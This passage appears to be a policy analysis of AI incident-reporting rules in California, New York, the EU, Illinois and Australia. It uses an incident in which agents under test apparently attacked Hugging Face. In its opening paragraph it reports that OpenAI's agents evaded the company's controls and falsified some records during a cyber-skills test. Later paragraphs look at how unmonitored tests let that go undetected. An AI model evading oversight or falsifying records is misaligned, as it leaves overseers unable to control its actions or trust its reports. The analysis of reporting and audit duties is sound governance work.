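The agent in the Medicare case injured nobody and is not known to have deceived OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to the fourth kind of incident, because agents evaded OpenAI's controls and falsified some records during a test of their cyber skills, not of their honesty. OpenAI could still dispute how much the episode increased catastrophic risk. Similar arguments are likely in New York, which amended its law in 2026 to bring it closer to California's.

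The EU rules also may not cover experimental research agents. Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, and these agents probably don't qualify. The duties for general-purpose models may apply to a developer's internal work, but lawyers were still disputing this in October. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with the California and EU laws. It covers models the company has released and, in some cases, internal use where a model might circumvent oversight.

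The reports also go to public authorities, not to the organisation whose system the agent entered. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI could have met its deadline by telling an office in California while Services Australia remained unaware. A regulator could pass on the warning, but a duty to notify the system's owner directly would more quickly reach those best placed to fix the weakness. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The rules could include a duty to notify the owner.

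Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An audit could find an incident that the developer has missed, so it could shorten the detection delay, which the reporting deadlines cannot do. But if audits were annual, a breach like the one in June could go unnoticed for almost 12 months, compared with the 54 days that OpenAI's own search took.

Audits are more likely to help by finding gaps in monitoring before an incident. An auditor at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 could have checked the list of tests against the list of monitored systems and seen that the cybersecurity tests were not monitored. The auditor would have needed access to internal systems and staff, because the company's published policies would not have shown the gap.
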